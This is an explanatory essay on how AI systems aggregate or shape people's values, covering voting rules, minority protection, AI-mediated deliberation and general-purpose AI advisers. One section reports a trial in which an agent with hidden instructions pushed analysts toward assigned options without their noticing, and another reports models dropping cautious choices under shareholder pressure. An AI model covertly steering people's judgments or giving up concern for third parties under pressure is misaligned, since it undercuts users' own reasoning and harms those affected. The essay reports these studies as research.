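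Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, once they have averaged the weights, the same option wins under all the usual voting rules. The averaged model describes the public as one typical person plus random variation, so it leaves out any division between opposing groups before the vote. This is why the result is consistent with the kidney example, where three rules gave three winners.

Averaging people's preferences avoids Arrow's theorem by using the strength of the preferences as well as their order. But the estimated strength also reflects how consistently a person answers. Someone who always makes the same choice gets larger weights than someone who wavers, and so has more influence on the average.

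### How a minority loses more than its share

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this averaging does to a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same weights, and asked how often the result matches the minority's preference when the groups disagree. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the average is an arrow between the two. When the groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel out, and the average points largely in the majority's direction.

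The figures below apply their geometry to a minority of 30 percent.

| Share of cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those cases that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30 percent of disputes, and it does worst when the groups disagree most.

These figures apply when people answer honestly. If the majority knows roughly what the minority will say, it can exaggerate its views just enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, there is no stable outcome. Visitors to a website about imaginary crashes had little reason to answer strategically, but hospital staff might if they know their answers will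 set policy.

Defenders of averaging can reply that majorities are supposed to win. A 30 percent minority always loses a single yes-or-no vote under majority rule, and few people call that tyranny. The objection is stronger for a system that makes thousands of decisions, because the same people can lose nearly every time.

### Protecting the minority

Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways of combining weights. Taking the median for each feature gives individuals no reason to lie, but in their two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person picked at random also removes the reason to lie, and it gives the minority its exact share on average. But critics doubt that a method that leaves so much to chance suits high-stakes decisions. If a hospital drew a new name for each kidney, two patients in identical positions could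 get opposite answers.

A designer can also give some groups more weight, as the food charity did when it gave its staff nearly half the votes. In the model behind the table, a minority of 30 percent would need 34 percent of the weight to win its share of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all cases, and 42 percent if they disagree on 83 percent of cases. The right weight depends on how often the groups disagree, so it will be wrong if their views change.

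Somebody also has to choose the weights. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people choose them democratically too, for instance through a council that discusses the question with expert advice. The council would then need a rule for settling disagreements among its members.

Another possibility is to protect whoever would be least satisfied. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method with an adjustable setting that runs from utilitarian, which maximizes total satisfaction, to egalitarian, which makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. The same idea can apply to five hotline officials, four of whom want a threshold of 0.1 and one of whom wants 0.5.

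| What the rule makes as small as possible | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|
| Total distance from everyone's ideal (utilitarian) | 0.10 |
| Total squared distance (the ordinary average) | 0.18 |
| Distance for the least satisfied person (egalitarian) | 0.30 |

The utilitarian rule gives the dissenter no influence, while the egalitarian rule gives that one person as much influence as the other four combined. The egalitarian rule also rewards exaggeration, because the dissenter, who wants a threshold of 0.5, can raise it to that level by claiming to want 0.9.

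### Treating an AI system as a voting rule

Bachmann and colleagues propose describing an entire finished AI system as a social choice function, a rule that takes people's preferences and returns a collective decision, whether or not its designers thought of it that way. They suggest judging the system by the conditions that theorists apply to voting rules. One common condition is that an option should never lose because it gained support. An auditor could test an allocation system for this by raising support for its chosen policy in the data and checking whether the system stops choosing it.

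The proposed framework also identifies points during development where stakeholders' preferences could enter, including the choice of training data, labels and objective. The earliest is the decision whether to build the system at all. The proposal does not include a test of any particular procedure. The framework could show where a system ignores people's preferences, but Arrow's theorem still applies, so an auditor will have to decide which of its conditions matter most.

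### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues question whether a group needs a single consensus. In their method, each person states how important various values are, how well each option serves those values, and how far they are willing to move from their position. A program links people with similar views and gradually adjusts their positions towards each other. It breaks a link when an agreement would take someone beyond their limit. This produces a set of groups, each with an agreement its members can accept.

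They tested this on survey data from two sources, including the European Values Study, and report that the agreements suited individuals substantially better than existing methods did. Several agreements can nearly always fit people more closely than one, so some improvement is to be expected.

How much this helps depends on whether people can live under different rules. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the method with four friends deciding whether to travel by private car or share a ride, and the friends could split up. A child-welfare hotline cannot use one threshold for families who fear missed abuse and another for families who fear intrusion, partly because the child may not share the parents' view. Only one patient can receive a given kidney. Here, separate agreements can show a decision-maker how people are divided, but someone still has to choose between the agreements.

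### Talking before deciding

The methods so far take people's views as given. But four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds just by explaining their reasons. One view is that a person's considered judgement after discussion is a better guide than their first answer, so designers should arrange discussion before counting votes. Feffer and colleagues also recommend debate, because they doubt that any voting rule can reconcile values that really conflict.

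Discussion in large groups is slow, and confident speakers tend to dominate it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler and colleagues, tested whether a language model could mediate. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions depend on a free exchange of reasons.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political or social question. One model drafts several statements that the group might share, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the most promising statement, and the system revises it.

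The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after mediation, but groups whose members only shared their opinions were not. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that the results also held in a citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the country's population.

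A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, but a machine that only matches human mediators could still be useful because it can serve many more groups. According to the Harvard summary, participants thought the system's statements presented the majority's position better than the human mediators' did, but found no significant difference in how well they included the minority's. Less division is not necessarily an improvement, because a group can also become more united when its minority gives in.

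Several critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted anyone to steer discussion towards consensus, and that doing so may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine predictions already involves a view of what discussion is for. The mediator has to weigh predicted endorsements against each other to pick a statement, so the problem of choosing a voting rule still has to be solved. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of public disputes.

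*The Ghost in the Habermas Machine*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. Participants in the Habermas Machine exchange text with a program and never have to speak to each other. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system also gives them no facts and looks only for common ground among people who are already informed. This lack of information would be a serious gap in a debate about kidney allocation, where many people do not know how long patients survive on dialysis.

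People may also find common ground without reaching a decision. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as whatever participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, even if they do not deeply believe it, and treats the system's statements as proposals for people to approve or reject. All nine stakeholders in the kidney example might endorse a statement that the policy should save lives and respect those who have waited, but they would still have to choose between A, B and C.

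Other systems show the range of opinion instead of seeking a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which has people vote on each other's comments and then maps the clusters of opinion, and work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents views in proportion to their support. Both approaches keep minority positions visible, but they too leave the final choice to someone else.

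*Habermolt* also points out that even a better mediator leaves deliberation limited, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Each representative would then need to know accurately what its person values, including on the close questions where people change their answers from one day to the next.

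## Whose values do general-purpose AI advisers bring to a decision?

A risk score estimates the likelihood of one outcome that its designers chose in advance, but a language model can take part in the whole decision by suggesting what to measure, doing the analysis, interpreting the result and arguing for an option. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

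Many of those decisions have no answer that anyone can check later. A city reviewing a job-training scheme has to decide whether success means higher wages or more people in work, and either is reasonable. Studies of automation bias count how often people accept wrong advice. Researchers can't do that when neither option is wrong, but they can still measure whose preference settled the choice.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

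Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a randomised trial on this question. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what effect something had) to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, and then had to recommend either offering the service to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent.

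Each analyst had five decisions to make, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
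| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Offer it to everyone |

Such choices can change the answer. Suppose the service raises productivity by 6 percent on 80 small farms and by 1 percent on 20 large ones, and the small farms grow 30 percent of the crop. Counting every farm equally gives an average gain of 5 percent, which passes the board's test. Weighting by production gives 2.5 percent, which fails it. Both calculations are correct, and choosing between them means deciding whether a small farm matters as much as a large one.

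For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

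On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers also express this as an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the difference between choosing an option 86 percent of the time when the agent favours it and 14 percent of the time when the agent opposes it.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By that stage analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's target, which left less room for persuasion. The researchers also tested whether the agent could draw people towards a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and also not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

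The agent could still affect the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, its leanings on the analytical decisions were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

### Persuaded, or just going along?

An analyst who has no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by using the one the agent suggests, and many of these analysts probably had no preference. In 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

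Cases in which analysts had already taken a side are harder to explain this way. When the agent then disagreed with them, 60 percent switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

Afterwards, analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when the researchers asked for reasons, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had given them, some almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. This need not be dishonest, since an argument's merit doesn't depend on its source. But a manager who reads the justifications can't tell how much of the thinking the analyst did.

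People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it, while the estate agents largely insisted they had relied on professional judgement.

The trial has several weaknesses. It used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Just under a third of them had two years or less of professional experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so it protects less than usual against choosing an analysis to suit the results. They also instructed the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent may do less often. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far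 people followed the agent, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The agent also prevented mistakes. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55 percent of the analyses done without AI by a comparison group had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Coin flips decided only what the agent favoured, so the people with and without AI may have differed in other ways. Still, such a large gap in serious flaws is a strong reason to keep the agent and look for ways to limit its influence.

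Help from AI does not guarantee fewer errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who used one AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. People with more expertise tended to break up the task and check the output, so they finished less of the test.

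### When everyone has the same adviser

Agents' leanings are not random in ordinary use, so they would not tend to cancel out across many projects as the random leanings in the trial would. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned views, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs, according to KIberblick.

Suppose five teams study the same question, and specialists working without AI would split evenly on one of the choices. All five teams would agree about 6 percent of the time. If they all used an agent with the same leaning and each followed it 86 percent of the time, they would agree about 47 percent of the time. A minister who receives five matching reports may count them as five confirmations when they mostly repeat one model's preference. Herdağdelen and colleagues are particularly worried about research on AI safety, where scientists may use a model to help them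 judge whether models are safe.

### How far will a model bend?

An organisation that dislikes a model's leaning can tell it to take a different view. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that this works only within limits the vendor has set. The organisation controls the model's instructions and its staff control their questions, but neither can change the training that gave the model its values. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations a model can realistically give.

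Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option that matched vendors' published values and one that served the company's interests. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either halt production or continue and monitor. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without pressure, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a reminder of duties to shareholders, a looming bankruptcy and a threat from competitors. Park counted a reversal when a model that mostly chose the cautious option without pressure chose it less than half the time under pressure.

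He tested small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| | Llama before training | Llama after training | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average rate of cautious answers in those dilemmas | 58% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
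| The same rate under pressure | 43% | 82% | 74% | 98% |
| Reversals | 20 of 30 (67%) | 5 of 57 (9%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty under any pressure tested. GPT-5 mini reversed on harm to third parties in 78 percent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11 percent, so a company's choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs its adviser will consider.

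Park explains the pattern with a formula. If a model chooses its favoured option with probability p₀, the smallest shift that brings it to an even split is

½ × ln(1 / (4p₀(1 − p₀))),

where the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is about 0.5 when p₀ is 0.90, 1.6 when it is 0.99 and 2.8 when it is 0.999. A model that is almost certain therefore needs a much larger push than one that merely leans.

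For the same reason, the reversal rates look more dramatic than the underlying changes. Untrained Llama started close to an even split, so a 15-point drop was usually enough to count as a reversal. Trained Llama fell by 10 points from a much higher start. GPT-5 mini fell by 26 points, more than either version of Llama, but reversed far less often than untrained Llama. Untrained models are also poor at answering questions, so untrained Llama's near-even split may partly reflect confused answers.

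Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem. His evidence for this is weaker, because he deliberately kept the prompts short, and a company might get better results by giving the model a detailed policy and the reasons for it. Rigidity can also be desirable. Most people would want an adviser that still recommends halting production when a factory manager mentions shareholders. Park recognises that a vendor who makes a model more flexible for legitimate requests may also make it more flexible for harmful ones.

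### Who comes first, shareholders or customers?

Park also had the two versions of Llama rank five stakeholders in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs when shareholders want higher margins and employees want to keep their jobs. He did not run this test on the commercial models.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
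| Shareholders' average rank | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.9 | 1.9 |

After training, the model also gave employees more weight. The changes for local communities and for sustainability, the fifth stakeholder, were not statistically significant. Training changed the model's priorities but left them about as unequal, with a total distance from equal weights of 0.32 before and 0.30 after. A firm that used either version would get a ranking of its stakeholders that nobody at the firm had chosen.

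Some firms might welcome that. Park suggests that, to avoid an argument, managers who can't agree may hand over exactly those decisions on which the model's limits rule out one side. They would then get less practice at settling such arguments.

### Three ways to reflect more than one view

No single set of priorities suits everyone who uses a general-purpose model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by the computer scientist Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a model can account for this. Suppose 70 percent of agricultural economists would count every farm equally and 30 percent would weight farms by production.

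- An Overton-pluralistic model presents both views with their reasons. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model weights by production if the cooperative asks it to, and then does so consistently.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives one answer at a time, but recommends equal weights in about 70 of every 100 conversations.

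The Overton approach, in which a model presents the range of reasonable views, suits a person facing one decision, although someone has to decide which views are reasonable. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 Americans on whether eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. The models averaged only between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that an answer adequately represents every distinct viewpoint.

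Park's experiment is a partial test of steerability, and a hard one, because it required models to move against their training. Sorensen and colleagues ran a broader test in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), using data from more than 40 sources. They found that the usual training of assistants made models worse at adapting to new preferences shown in examples and at matching the spread of people's answers. A different training method often reversed the damage, so making a model useful does not seem to require these losses.

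For the distributional kind, *SimBench* (2025), by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, compared models' answers with those of real populations across 20 datasets. The best model at the time scored about 41 out of 100. Training models to be assistants raised their scores on questions where most people agree but lowered them on questions where people differ, which are the ones that matter here.

Matching an adviser's answers to the spread of opinion in a population would make it less likely that five teams using the same adviser all get the same advice. It does little for a single user, who would get a minority view 30 percent of the time without knowing it. It also treats an opinion's popularity as a reason to offer it as advice, even if the opinion is a prejudice.

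### Public input and Anthropic's constitution

Someone still has to write the principles a vendor uses to train its model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to help in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals through Pol.is. The researchers chose the voting rule, keeping statements that had broad support in both main opinion groups, and turned those statements into a constitution, a written list of principles. They then trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers using that list.

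About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

The experiment shows that a company can build public input into a model without making it less capable. The experiment is less helpful on contested values, because the researchers left out the statements that divided people. Nearly everyone can support a rule that an adviser should be impartial, but that rule doesn't settle whether to weight farms equally. The participants also all came from one country, while companies sell the same models around the world.

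In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution it had written for its AI model, Claude. Under this constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make the decisions that are theirs, and voice disagreement without taking over. It should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and help people reason for themselves. On divisive political questions, it should act like a judge or civil servant, who serves people of all opinions and usually keeps their own private. It should also avoid false balance where the evidence is clear, and treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

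The agent in Anthropic's trial had instructions to argue for one side, so the trial doesn't test whether these principles work. The runs without assigned views are more relevant but not decisive, because the 91 percent figure covers only the agent's choices. An agent can make the same choice every time and still explain the alternative fairly.

### Should an adviser have opinions?

An official who decides on behalf of the public has good reason to want a neutral AI adviser. Voters can remove the official, or the politicians above them, but not the model's vendor. A popular model's leaning can also shift decisions in the same direction across thousands of offices, rather than in just one, as a human adviser's bias would.

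Complete neutrality is impossible, as Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper on political neutrality in AI, but they treat it as something to approximate. An AI agent analysing productivity, for example, has to choose how to measure it before it can produce a number. The agent could ask the user about every such choice, but Mitchell and colleagues' work on approval fatigue suggests that users would soon agree without reading. Long lists of considerations can also make the important one easy to miss.

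An openly opinionated adviser at least gives people a definite case to examine, and they can allow for a bias they know about. Courts rely on something similar when they hear a lawyer for each side. Park cites the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that advocates present information selectively but competition between them limits this.

The trial is evidence against relying on a single advocate. Its agent argued openly and honestly, but analysts still adopted its position most of the time, without hearing why a competent colleague might disagree. Telling them about the agent's leaning might have helped, but in Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings about AI errors barely reduced mistakes while the advice was on the screen.

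An adviser that instead shares the user's own opinions also poses a risk. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes "perspective mirroring", in which a personalised assistant adopts the user's way of seeing a question and plays down inconvenient evidence. According to MIT IDE, the business researcher Michael Schrage similarly argues that an agent that fits someone's past preferences can keep them from changing their mind.

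Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Arguing for each option looks more promising, because most analysts in the trial who had already taken a side abandoned it when the agent disagreed. Asking for users' views first may therefore not protect those views for long.

Agents also make a more thorough remedy practical. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, which would take one person weeks but an agent perhaps an afternoon. The agent could run all of them and report which decisions change the recommendation. Turner likewise wants to be able to explain how his conclusions would change under other choices before he puts his name to an analysis. The analyst can safely leave the comparison method to the agent if it makes no difference, but if the result depends on whether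 small farms count as much as large ones, the analyst should ask the cooperative's members. The members should also see the full list of decisions, because an agent that draws up the list can leave out the one they care about most.
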